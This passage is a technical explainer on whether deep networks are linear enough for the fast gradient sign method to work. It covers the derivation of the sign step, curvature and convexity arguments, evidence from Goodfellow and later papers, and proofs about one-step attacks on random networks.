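# Local linearity of deep networks and when gradient steps raise the loss

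## What the fast gradient sign method assumes

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. For images, the alteration is often too small for a person to notice. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) produces such inputs with little computation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and showed that it fooled several kinds of image classifier. FGSM raises or lowers every input value by the same small amount, and a single gradient computation determines all the directions.

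A gradient gives the slope of a function at one point. The fast gradient sign method computes one gradient and then takes a full-sized step, so it depends on the slope staying roughly the same along the way. Deep networks contain many nonlinear units, so the slope may change. Some researchers hold that networks are still linear enough for the step to work. Others hold that networks curve in exactly the direction of the step, and still others that the answer depends on how the network was trained.

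The classifiers take an input x, such as an image represented as a list of n pixel values, and return one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class. In this example it is 0.41 if the true class is the first one and 2.41 if it is the last.

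An attacker raises the loss by changing the input x while keeping the network's weights fixed. To do this, the attacker uses the input gradient g, the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each input value, which backpropagation computes efficiently.

Arguments about linearity mostly concern the loss, while experiments mostly count errors, and a higher loss does not always mean an error. With c classes, a loss above log c guarantees an error, because the true class then has a probability below 1/c and some other class must have a higher one. A loss below log 2 guarantees a correct answer, and between these two values either can happen.

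### Which sign goes with which loss

Published formulas for FGSM sometimes carry a plus and sometimes a minus. Both can be right. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give the two versions side by side:

x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss for the true label)

x − ε · sign(gradient of the loss for a target label)

Here ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any single input value. The plus version pushes the input away from the right answer, and the minus version pulls it towards a wrong answer that the attacker has picked. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, print only the minus version, which works as an attack because its loss is computed for the target label. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, likewise note that in attacks on networks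 that read programs, the direction has to match the label the attacker chooses.

To first order, a step along the gradient of the true label's loss raises that loss, while a step in the opposite direction lowers it and makes the network more confident in the correct answer. An attacker follows the negated gradient only if it is the gradient of something they want to reduce, such as the true class's logit or the loss for a chosen wrong label.

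### Deriving the step

Write δ for the change to the input and L for the true label's loss. The first-order Taylor expansion is

L(x + δ) = L(x) + g·δ + R

where g·δ is the sum of each gradient entry times the corresponding change, and R is everything the straight-line approximation leaves out. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) states the usual assumption openly: the step is so small that R can be neglected. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, a software package of attacks, describe gradient-based attacks as a whole in these terms.

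Once R is gone, the attacker has to make g·δ as large as possible while keeping every entry of δ between −ε and +ε. The entries do not interact, so the attacker can settle them one at a time. Where the gradient entry is positive, the best change is +ε, and where it is negative, −ε. Where it is zero the choice makes no difference, and *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) sets sign(0) to 0. The best step is therefore δ = ε·sign(g). Each entry contributes ε times its own absolute value, so the predicted gain in loss is

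ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|), or ε‖g‖₁ for short.

For a gradient of (0.3, −0.5, 0.1) and ε = 0.1, the step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and the predicted increase in the loss is 0.1 × (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.09. Each additional input value adds a term to this sum, so a tiny change to every pixel can have a large total effect.

The best first-order step depends on how δ is limited. If its Euclidean length can be at most ε, the best step points along g, with a predicted gain of ε times the gradient's Euclidean length. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) proves the general rule, in which the gain is ε times the dual norm of the gradient, and *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) derives the same first-order gain. The FGSM step goes to a corner of the box of allowed changes and is usually not parallel to the gradient. FGSM therefore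 relies on linearity along sign(g), a direction in which pixels with a negligible gradient move as far as the important ones.

*Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) contains a lemma that the sign step comes within an error of order ε² of the best possible attack. The lemma is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that the error is small in practice. The error bound is a constant times ε², and the lemma gives no value for the constant, which depends on how sharply the loss curves. The attacker's ε also doesn't shrink to zero.

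For two-class logistic regression, the sign step is the best attack without any approximation. The loss depends on the input only through a weighted sum w·x, and it always rises as that sum moves the wrong way. An attacker can shift the sum by at most ε‖w‖₁, and the sign step shifts it by exactly that amount, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out. The loss is still curved, so the linear prediction of how much it will rise is wrong even though the direction is optimal. The argument is weaker with more than two classes, because one perturbation usually cannot line up with every class's weights at once.

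Two variants of FGSM appear throughout the later evidence. One is projected gradient descent (PGD), which replaces the single long step with many short ones. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the attacker moves every input value by a small α in the direction of the gradient's sign, brings the result back inside the allowed box if it has left it, computes a new gradient there, and repeats. (The "descent" is on the negative of the loss, so it climbs the loss itself.) Kurakin and colleagues used nearly the same procedure, moving each pixel by one level out of 255 at a time and taking ten steps for a budget of 8. They write that iterative methods typically do not rely on an approximation of the model. This is slightly overstated, since each step still depends on the local slope holding, though only over α rather than the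 whole budget.

Adversarial training is the corresponding defence. Mądry and colleagues formulate it as finding weights that minimise the average loss after an attacker has maximised the loss on each training input within the budget. Nobody can solve the attacker's maximisation exactly for a deep network, so single-step adversarial training uses a linear approximation and trains the network on inputs perturbed by one FGSM step. The defence therefore relies on the same linearity assumption as the attack. If that assumption fails during training, the network trains on weaker attacks than those it is supposed to withstand.

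### Three meanings of "approximately linear"

People who call a network approximately linear may be claiming any of three things, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

The most literal claim is that x and its perturbed version lie in the same affine piece, a region of inputs over which a single matrix W and vector b describe the whole network. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network is a chain of linear maps and added constants. In *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) write the logits in this case as Wᵀx + b, where W and b combine all the layers.

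A different assumption is that the gradient stays nearly constant between the clean image and the perturbed one. This is local linearity in the proper sense, where the linearisation error (the gap between the true loss and the predicted one) stays small across the perturbation budget. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* similarly assumes that the gradient does not change rapidly in a small region. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) states a measurable condition that the gradients at the two images should remain highly correlated for a one-step attack to be strong.

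The weakest claim is that the loss is higher after the step than before it. If s = sign(g), the change in loss is exactly ε times the average slope in direction s along the path from x to x + εs. The claim therefore requires only that this average be positive, and the slope may double, halve, or turn negative along part of the path.

These claims differ in more than strength. A network can cross hundreds of affine pieces with a steady gradient if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes. The gradient of the loss can also differ greatly between two points on the same piece, because the softmax and the logarithm make the loss nonlinear even where the logits are linear. Suppose there are two classes and the true class leads by 6 logits. The loss is then 0.0025, and it rises by only about 0.0025 for each logit of lead that the attacker removes. If a step reduces the lead linearly by 12 logits,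 the wrong class ends up leading by 6. The first-order prediction for the increase in loss is 0.03, but the actual increase is 6.0, and the gradient at the end is about 400 times its size at the start. The attack succeeds even though the linear approximation is very inaccurate.

A steady gradient guarantees that the loss rises. The gradient can also change along the path, as long as the absolute changes in its entries add up to less than ‖g‖₁ at every point, because the slope along s then stays positive. But a rise in loss doesn't imply that the gradient was steady. When FGSM fools a network, the result supports the claim that the loss rises, but it doesn't show how many affine pieces the step crossed or whether the gradient stayed constant.

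### A quadratic model of the loss

The simplest way to see how a step can go wrong is to keep one more term of the expansion. Along the direction s, let a be the slope of the loss at x, which equals ‖g‖₁, and let b be its curvature. Then

change after an ascent step = aε + bε²/2

change after an opposite step = −aε + bε²/2

If a = 2, the linear prediction for the ascent step is 2ε whether b is −100 or +100.

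| ε | Linear prediction, ascent | Ascent, b = −100 | Ascent, b = +100 | Opposite, b = −100 | Opposite, b = +100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.020 | +0.015 | +0.025 | −0.025 | −0.015 |
| 0.02 | +0.040 | +0.020 | +0.060 | −0.060 | −0.020 |
| 0.03 | +0.060 | +0.015 | +0.105 | −0.105 | −0.015 |
| 0.04 | +0.080 | 0 | +0.160 | −0.160 | 0 |
| 0.05 | +0.100 | −0.025 | +0.225 | −0.225 | +0.025 |

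With negative curvature, the ascent step raises the loss most at ε = 0.02, leaves it unchanged at 0.04, and lowers it beyond that. With positive curvature, the ascent step raises the loss more than predicted, but the opposite step also raises it above its starting value once ε passes 0.04. In general, the turning point is at ε = a/|b| and the break-even point is at twice that, so the linear prediction can fail at the same ε for a steep slope as for a shallow one if the curvature is proportionally larger.

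The step sizes in this example are realistic, although the curvature is invented. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of 0.02 is about 5 of the 255 levels in an ordinary image and 0.04 is about 10. Kurakin and colleagues report FGSM results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for budgets from 2 to 32 levels. Their results for a one-step attack towards the least likely class show a hint of the same shape. The attack cut a normally trained network's accuracy from 78.4% to 30.8% at a budget of 2 and to 27.2% at 4 and 8, but at 16 accuracy rose to 29.5%. These figures are based on errors, and the attack descends the loss of a wrong label, so they do not measure b for the true label's loss. They are still consistent with the idea that lengthening a step along a fixed direction eventually stops helping the attack.

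Under this model, the changes in loss after the two steps add up to bε², so three evaluations of the loss (at x, x + εs and x − εs) are enough to work out b. Curvature can also make the result depend on how FGSM is run. The implementation that Rauber and colleagues describe computes the gradient once and then searches for the smallest step that causes an error. If the loss has negative curvature, this search can succeed with a step of 0.02 when a fixed step of 0.05 in the same direction would fail.

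For a ReLU network, b in the quadratic model has to be a summary of the bending between x and the end of the step, not the second derivative at x. The logits of such a network have zero second derivatives at almost every point, a fact that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) regard as too local to matter for attacks. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, they therefore measure curvature by comparing the gradient at x with the gradient a finite distance h away and dividing the difference by h. A real loss may also vary in ways that no single b captures, for instance by dipping and then recovering.

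### Why an ascent step cannot fail while the logits are affine

Taken literally, local linearity means that the inputs before and after the step lie on the same affine piece of the network. The logits are then exactly affine in the input along the step, so the ascent step cannot lower the loss.

In terms of the logits z, the cross-entropy loss for true class y is

log(e^z₁ + … + e^z_c) − z_y

The matrix of second derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of class probabilities. The curvature in any direction v is therefore Σp_j·v_j² − (Σp_j·v_j)². This is the variance of the numbers v_j when class j has probability p_j, so it is never negative, and the loss is convex in the logits. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) prove the same thing by a different route in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*.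 *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?* (2022) also shows that no eigenvalue of the matrix exceeds the largest value of 2p_k(1 − p_k), which is at most one half.

A convex function of an affine function is convex. Inside one affine piece, therefore, the loss is convex in the input too, and Singla and colleagues give its second-derivative matrix in closed form as W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ. A convex function never falls below its tangent line, and the tangent line is precisely the first-order approximation that FGSM uses. Hence

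L(x + εs) ≥ L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ ≥ L(x)

The loss rises by at least the predicted gain. Clipping the perturbed pixels back to the valid range can shrink an entry of the step but cannot reverse its sign, so the clipped step still does not lower the loss.

If an ascent step lowers the true label's loss, and the attacker computed the gradient correctly and on the same network (for example, with no random dropout between the two evaluations), then the logits must be nonlinear somewhere along the step. The softmax and cross-entropy cannot cause the drop, because together they are convex in the logits.

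An ascent step can lower the loss of a ReLU network even when the loss has no negative curvature at the input. Yao and colleagues prove that for a ReLU network the second-derivative matrix of the loss in the input has no negative eigenvalues at almost every point, and they call the attacker's problem "saddle-free" on that basis. They also note that the loss is not convex overall, because of what happens where a ReLU switches. For example, take two classes and a single input value x, and let the wrong class's lead over the true class be x − 2·max(0, x − 1), which one ReLU is enough to produce. The lead rises until x = 1 and then falls. At x = 0 the loss is 0.69 with a slope of 0.5, so a linear estimate predicts that an ascent step of length 3 will raise the loss to 2.19. The step actually lowers it to 0.31. The loss has non-negative curvature at every point except x = 1, where its slope switches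 from positive to negative, and second derivatives computed at the input can't detect that switch.

The same caution applies to an encouraging result of Singla and colleagues. They prove that when there are many classes and the prediction is confident, the second-derivative matrix has essentially one direction, nearly parallel to the gradient. They also compared saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most to a prediction, with and without the second-order term, using 1,000 random ImageNet images and a standard network (ResNet-50). The maps were much the same when confidence was high and differed when it was low. This is good evidence about curvature within a piece, but it doesn't cover steps long enough to leave the piece.

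When the logits are affine in the input, the loss is convex, so an ascent step cannot lower it. With at least three classes, however, a step in the opposite direction can also raise the loss. Suppose the true class and wrong class A both have logit 0 and wrong class B has logit −3, which gives a loss of 0.72. Suppose also that the opposite step lowers A's logit by 1 per unit of distance and raises B's by 1. The loss falls to 0.37 at a distance of 1.5, returns to 0.72 at 3, where A and B have swapped logits, and reaches 1.32 at 4 as B's logit keeps rising. This cannot happen with two classes and affine logits, because there is no second wrong class whose logit could rise. A fall in the loss after an ascent step therefore proves that the logits are not affine, but a rise after an opposite step may be due only to the convexity of the loss.

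## The argument that networks are linear enough to attack in one step

Researchers first attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that models with many inputs are vulnerable because they are too linear. They worked out the argument for linear models, then used FGSM to test whether it applies to deep networks. By 2016, even critics such as Tanay and Griffin, in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted".

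### How many tiny changes add up

An ordinary digital image stores each pixel value as one of 256 levels and loses any finer difference. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a sensible classifier should therefore ignore changes too small for the format to record. A linear model with enough inputs can't ignore such changes.

Take a model whose score is w·x. As with logistic regression, the best step moves every input in line with the sign of its weight and shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁. With n inputs and a mean absolute weight of m, that shift is

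εmn

A 32 × 32 colour image has n = 3072 values. With m = 0.05 and ε = 8/255, the shift is 0.0314 × 0.05 × 3072, or about 4.8. If the score is the log-odds between two classes, this shift is enough to take a model from 92% confidence in the right class to 92% confidence in the wrong one.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If each pixel moves independently by +ε or −ε with equal probability, and all the weights have size m, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical shift is εm√n, or about 0.09. The aligned perturbation changes each pixel by the same amount but moves the score about 55 times as far (the square root of 3072).

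Large networks show the same contrast. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested five networks on 100 ImageNet photographs that all five classified correctly. Gaussian noise with a root-mean-square change of about 24 levels out of 255 lowered the networks' accuracy to between 67% and 86%. Steps of about the same size along each network's own gradient lowered it to between 1% and 5%.

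Under the formula εmn, vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of inputs only if m stays fixed. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues showed in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that standard initialisation makes the weights smaller as the number of inputs rises, in proportion to 1/√n, so the shift grows only as √n. Doubling the width and height of the image above raises n to 12,288 and halves m to 0.025. The shift is then 9.6, compared with 19.3 if m had stayed fixed, while the typical shift from random noise stays at 0.09. To check this on trained networks, they enlarged the images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by copying pixels, and trained a network at each size. The average ‖g‖₁ grew with √n and vulnerability rose with it, though strong adversarial training removed the effect.

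Tanay and Griffin objected more fundamentally. According to *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati, 2021), the linear explanation predicts that every linear classifier has adversarial examples and that the problem worsens as the number of inputs grows. Tanay and Griffin built a linear classifier with no adversarial examples, and found a case in which more inputs did not make the problem worse. Their counterexample is a fair warning, because whether a shift of εmn causes an error also depends on the right class's lead. A shift of 4.8 causes an error only if that lead is less than 4.8, and a larger image can increase the lead as well as the shift. But Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs, and the counterexample doesn't refute that.

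### Why deep networks might behave like linear models

Goodfellow and colleagues extend the argument from a single dot product to deep networks by pointing out that designers prefer units that are close to linear. Backpropagation multiplies derivatives layer by layer, so training goes more smoothly when the units' derivatives neither vanish nor vary much. ReLUs are linear on each side of zero, and a maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process sequences, carry information forward largely by addition.

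A sigmoid unit squeezes any input into the range from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve whose middle is nearly straight. The curve's slope is 0.25 at an input of 0 and still 0.20 at 1, but below 0.01 at 5. A network whose units mostly sat at the flat ends would hardly learn, so practitioners tune sigmoid networks to stay near the middle. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the near-linearity that makes a model easy to train also makes it easy to attack.

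This argument gives good reason to expect near-linear behaviour but doesn't prove it. A ReLU bends at only one point, but a network contains many thousands of ReLUs, and a single attack step can switch many of them on or off. Experiments are needed to determine whether the resulting bends matter.

### What FGSM did to the models of 2014

Most of the experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

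| Model | Data | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax regression (no hidden layer) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network (no hidden layer) | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

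These error rates come from undefended 2014 models and are little guide to how FGSM would affect a network trained to resist it. Goodfellow and colleagues cut the maxout network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on FGSM examples. The budgets also have to be judged against the scale of the data. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the pixel range. A change that large is easy to see, but the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed images whose values have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so each value moved by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

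For logistic regression, where FGSM is the best attack within the budget, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Because the model is linear, FGSM reduces the right class's lead by exactly ε‖w‖₁, so 99% of the images had a smaller lead than that. We can't infer the same from a maxout network's error rate, because nobody knows in advance how far the step moves the network's score.

Several control experiments count against other explanations. Averaging the outputs of twelve maxout networks did not help much. The group misclassified 91.1% of the examples aimed at all twelve and 87.9% of those aimed at only one member. A generative model, which learns the distribution of the images as well as their labels, misclassified 97.5%. A maxout network trained on random ±ε noise still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% without the noise. That fits the arithmetic above, because random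 noise rarely lines up with the weights, so training on it does little to prepare the network for a perturbation that does.

### The comparison with RBF networks

If linearity causes the problem, a model that is far from linear should be harder to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tried radial basis function (RBF) networks, in which a class's score is high only near a particular point in input space and decays with distance, whereas a linear score keeps growing as the input moves further in the right direction.

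The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the FGSM examples, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test images. In effect, it detected no digit in the examples it misclassified. The maxout network's average confidence in its mistakes was 97.6%. On pure Gaussian noise, the maxout network assigned more than 50% probability to some digit for 98.35% of the images, and the RBF network did so for none.

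The comparison supports the claim that a model makes confident mistakes when its scores keep growing with distance. It is weaker evidence about why the mistakes occur, since the RBF network was wrong more than half the time. The two models also differ in far more than linearity. An RBF network without hidden layers has little capacity and generalises poorly. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper models with enough quadratic behaviour to resist the attack, the models had high error even on the training set.

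### Why different models make the same mistakes

An adversarial example built for one model often fools another, and the two models often choose the same wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as further evidence that networks are close to linear. They argued that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier one would learn from the same data, so a perturbation that lines up with one model's weights also lines up with the others'. This explanation works well for models that really are linear. Goodfellow's later overview, *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), shows two logistic regressions that learned similar weights from different subsets of the 3s and 7s.

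"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested the idea on a deep network by building FGSM examples for a maxout network and giving them to a softmax regression and an RBF network. When the maxout network and the other model both misclassified an example, softmax regression chose the maxout network's wrong class 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%. Picking at random among the nine wrong digits would match the maxout network's choice about 11% of the time.

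The theory predicts the higher agreement for the linear model. The RBF network's 54.3% is harder to explain, because that network was supposed to be nonlinear. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the RBF network also agreed with softmax regression 53.6% of the time, and inferred that it has a strong linear component. Resemblance between digits could explain the same figures, since almost any classifier, linear or not, is more likely to mistake a damaged 4 for a 9 than for a 0.

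The explanation from shared weights is harder to support on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five networks were almost at right angles to one another. Yet gradient steps computed on one network, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 levels, cut the accuracy of the others to between 7% and 25%. With a related attack that optimises the perturbation over many steps, pairs of fooled networks gave the same wrong label, out of 999 possibilities, between 13% and 40% of the time.

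Nearly perpendicular gradients don't refute the linear view outright, since it only requires a direction with a positive dot product with the other model's gradient and a large enough ε. A change of 23 levels is large. When Liu and colleagues shrank the optimised attack's changes to between 1 and 2 levels, the examples still fooled the network they were built for, but the other networks classified at least 84% of them correctly.

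Transfer between models also has explanations that don't need linearity. Ilyas and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that images contain patterns that predict the label well but that small perturbations can overturn, and that different models learn the same fragile patterns from similar data. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, including Goodfellow, found in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) that adversarial examples span a connected region of about 25 dimensions, a good part of which two models can share. This agrees with Goodfellow's claim that adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than isolated pockets. But they also constructed cases in which transfer fails, and found that the decision boundaries of different models lie close together in arbitrary directions, including harmless ones. This closeness can explain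 transfer whether or not the models behave linearly between the clean image and the boundary.

### The trace along the attack direction

The most direct evidence in the 2014 paper is a plot for a single image. Goodfellow and colleagues moved a handwritten 4 along a fixed FGSM direction and recorded all ten logits of an undefended maxout network as they varied the step size ε. The original digit is at ε = 0, positive values are ascent steps, and negative values are steps in the opposite direction.

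Each logit is piecewise linear when plotted against ε, though the probabilities and the loss are not. The piecewise linearity is expected, since any network built from maxout units has piecewise linear logits along any line. The plot also shows that the linear pieces are long enough to see.

Goodfellow and colleagues write that almost any sufficiently large ε produces an adversarial example as long as one moves in "the correct direction", meaning the direction that raises the loss. As ε grows in that direction, a wrong class gets the highest score and keeps it across a wide range, and the logits become extreme as the image stops looking like a digit. The network also misclassifies the image when ε is negative enough, so it classifies the image correctly only in a band around the original.

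Such a band doesn't require any bends in the logits. If all ten logits were straight lines, the true class would still have the highest logit on a single unbroken interval. The interval ends on both sides if different wrong classes gain on the true class in opposite directions, as in the earlier three-class example.

If a network's logits are affine along a line, the network can't return to the right answer after going wrong. Liu and colleagues found such returns on ImageNet. They moved one image along the gradient of VGG-16 and tracked the answers of another network, ResNet-152. As the step lengthened, ResNet-152 went from right to wrong three times, returning to the right answer after the first two, so its logits cannot have been affine along that line. This doesn't contradict the 2014 trace, because the direction came from a different network, but it shows that a trace of one digit through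 one network establishes little about networks in general.

### What a successful one-step attack proves

Goodfellow and colleagues offered the success of this one-step attack as evidence for their linear interpretation. But a step can raise the loss enough to change the network's answer even if the network isn't linear along that step. Suppose the right class leads by 2, the gradient predicts that the step will reduce the lead by 4.8, and the lead actually falls by 2.1 before levelling off. The attack works, although the lead fell by less than half the predicted amount.

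A higher error rate under FGSM does not mean that a network is more linear. For example, two exactly linear models with 3072 inputs might have mean absolute weights of 0.05 and 0.02. At ε = 8/255, the sign step shifts their scores by 4.8 and 1.9, so an image with a lead of 3 is misclassified by the first model but not by the second. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), a study of how to alter data so that networks cannot learn usefully from it, nevertheless measures linearity by the drop in accuracy under FGSM. A larger drop could equally come from steeper slopes or smaller leads.

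In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) ran a better test, comparing the scores of three ImageNet networks, without the softmax, with a straight line. They first tested the strong claim that the whole network acts as one linear classifier. If it did, the score for the perturbation alone would equal the change in score from adding it to the image, but the two were unrelated. They then found the smallest perturbation that caused a misclassification, drew a straight line from the score at the clean image to the score at twice that perturbation, and measured how far the real score strayed from the line. The deviation was orders of magnitude smaller than the error from treating the whole network as linear. For larger perturbations, the score stopped changing at the same pace, which they attributed to more ReLUs outputting zero.

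This is stronger evidence for approximate linearity near the image than any error rate, but it doesn't establish what FGSM assumes. A line drawn through both ends of a curve matches the curve at those ends by construction, but its slope may differ from the slope at the clean image, which is the one FGSM uses. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses a similar measure, summing the squared gaps between the score and a linear reference up to twice the critical ε.

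How well the linear account holds depends heavily on the size of the step. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues limited perturbations to 0.5% of the pixel range, a little over one level out of 255, in their main tests on CIFAR-10. At that size, the average gradient norm predicted a network's vulnerability almost perfectly whatever the training method, and defences based only on the gradient also worked against iterative attacks.

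The evidence for linearity is weaker at larger budgets. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the error rate under FGSM on ImageNet is about 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 levels. If the logits were affine over that range, the shift in every lead would grow sixteenfold, and an image could survive a budget of 32 only if it had lost less than a sixteenth of its lead over each wrong class at a budget of 2. About a third of the images survive throughout. Kurakin and colleagues fooled their network in more than 99% of cases with an iterative method, so these images are not simply hard to attack.

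## Proofs that one gradient step works on random networks

Experiments with FGSM don't show how close to linear a network's response is between the clean image and the perturbed one. A series of papers that began in 2020 proves that most networks with random weights are so close to linear, over the distance an attacker needs, that one gradient step changes their classification. Training normally starts from random weights, so the theorems describe networks just before training.

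### The linear case

The theorems concern networks with a single output f(x), whose sign gives the class. The input x has d entries and a Euclidean length of √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. Because an untrained network's classifications aren't expected to be correct, an attack counts as successful if a change much shorter than x flips the sign of f.

Suppose f is the linear function f(x) = w·x, where the input x has length √d and the weights are independent Gaussians with variance 1/d. The output is then a standard Gaussian, and the gradient is w, whose length is close to 1. A step of length |f(x)| along w, in the direction that shrinks the output, brings the output to zero, and any longer step changes its sign. If d = 10,000, the input has length 100, and a step of length 2 changes the sign in about 95% of cases. A step in a random direction would have to be about as long as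 the input to change the sign.

No other attack can do much better than the gradient step. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) point out in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that flipping the sign of a random linear function takes a change of order ‖x‖/√d, which here is of order 1.

The linear argument still works for a nonlinear network if the gradient of its output, ∇f, changes little over a distance of about |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖. Proofs that a one-step attack works differ mainly in how they establish this condition and for which networks.

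### From gradient flow to a single step

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied fully connected ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that gradient flow, the limit of infinitely many tiny gradient steps, flips the output after a distance of order 1, up to logarithmic factors. The probability of this tends to 1 as the input dimension d grows.

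Their proof shows that the gradient stays above a fixed minimum length near x, because few active units switch off within the relevant ball and the weights of the remaining units are enough to maintain that length. An attacker who keeps following the gradient will therefore eventually push the output through zero. But the gradient may change direction along the way, so the theorem supports attacks with many small steps, such as PGD, and doesn't guarantee that a single long step will work.

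A year later, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one step is enough. Their network has one hidden layer of k units:

f(x) = (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + a_kψ(w_k·x)) / √k

Each weight vector w has independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/d, so its length is close to 1. Each a is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the activation function ψ is either a ReLU or a smooth function. Bubeck and colleagues describe their theorems as theoretical confirmation of the linear explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed.

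### The two-layer proof in numbers

Take a ReLU network with d = 10,000 inputs and k = 100,000 hidden units. The input has length 100.

Each w·x is a standard Gaussian, and its mean square after the ReLU is one half. The k terms have random signs and largely cancel, so their sum grows only as √k, and dividing by √k removes that growth. The output therefore has a typical size of √½, or about 0.7, for any d and k.

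The gradient is the sum of a·w over the active units, divided by √k. About half the units are active, and because the signs are random, the squared length of the sum is on average the sum of the vectors' squared lengths, so the gradient's length is also about 0.7.

If the gradient stayed constant, a step of length 1 would change the output by 0.7 and bring a typical output to zero. A step of length 3, only 3% of the input's length, would change the output by 2.1, three times its typical size.

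We still have to check that the gradient stays nearly constant. A unit switches on or off during the step if w·x changes sign. A fixed step of length 3 turns the input by about 0.03 radians, and the probability that a unit switches is that angle divided by π, or about 1%. So around 1,000 of the 100,000 units switch. Each adds or removes a vector of length 1/√k with a random sign, so together they change the gradient by about √(1,000/100,000), or 0.1. Even if the whole change opposes the step, the slope stays above 0.6 and the output moves by at least 1.8.

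These figures are estimates for one fixed direction. The attacker's direction depends on the network's random weights, so Bubeck and colleagues bound the change in the gradient for every direction at once. They first bound it on a fine grid of possible steps, then bound how much the gradient can change between grid points. That change is small if the activation is smooth, but with ReLUs the gradient can jump, so they have to bound how many units can switch on or off over very short distances.

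For ReLU networks, the attacker doesn't need the gradient. Bubeck and colleagues note that the sum of a·w over all units, active or not, also works as an attack direction and doesn't depend on the input. An exactly linear model has the same property, because its gradient is the same everywhere.

### Which way the attacker moves

These proofs use the gradient of the output f, not of a loss. To flip the sign of f(x), the attacker moves against ∇f when f(x) is positive and along ∇f when it is negative. Bubeck and colleagues therefore require the step's multiplier to have the opposite sign to f(x), and they prove that such a step flips the output's sign with probability at least 1 − δ. The failure probability δ can be chosen in advance, but a smaller δ requires a longer step and larger networks.

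When the output f is positive, a step against ∇f is an ascent step on the usual loss, log(1 + e^−f), whose gradient is −∇f/(1 + e^f). The same bounds imply that a step of the same length along ∇f moves the output further from zero, because the slope keeps its sign in that direction too.

### Three distance scales

Bubeck and colleagues distinguish three ranges of distance from an input. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, use the same ranges and argue that linearity should be studied separately in each.

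- At the **microscopic** scale, as Melamed and colleagues define it, the input stays on one affine piece. In the example above, the nearest switch lies at a distance of only about 0.00001.
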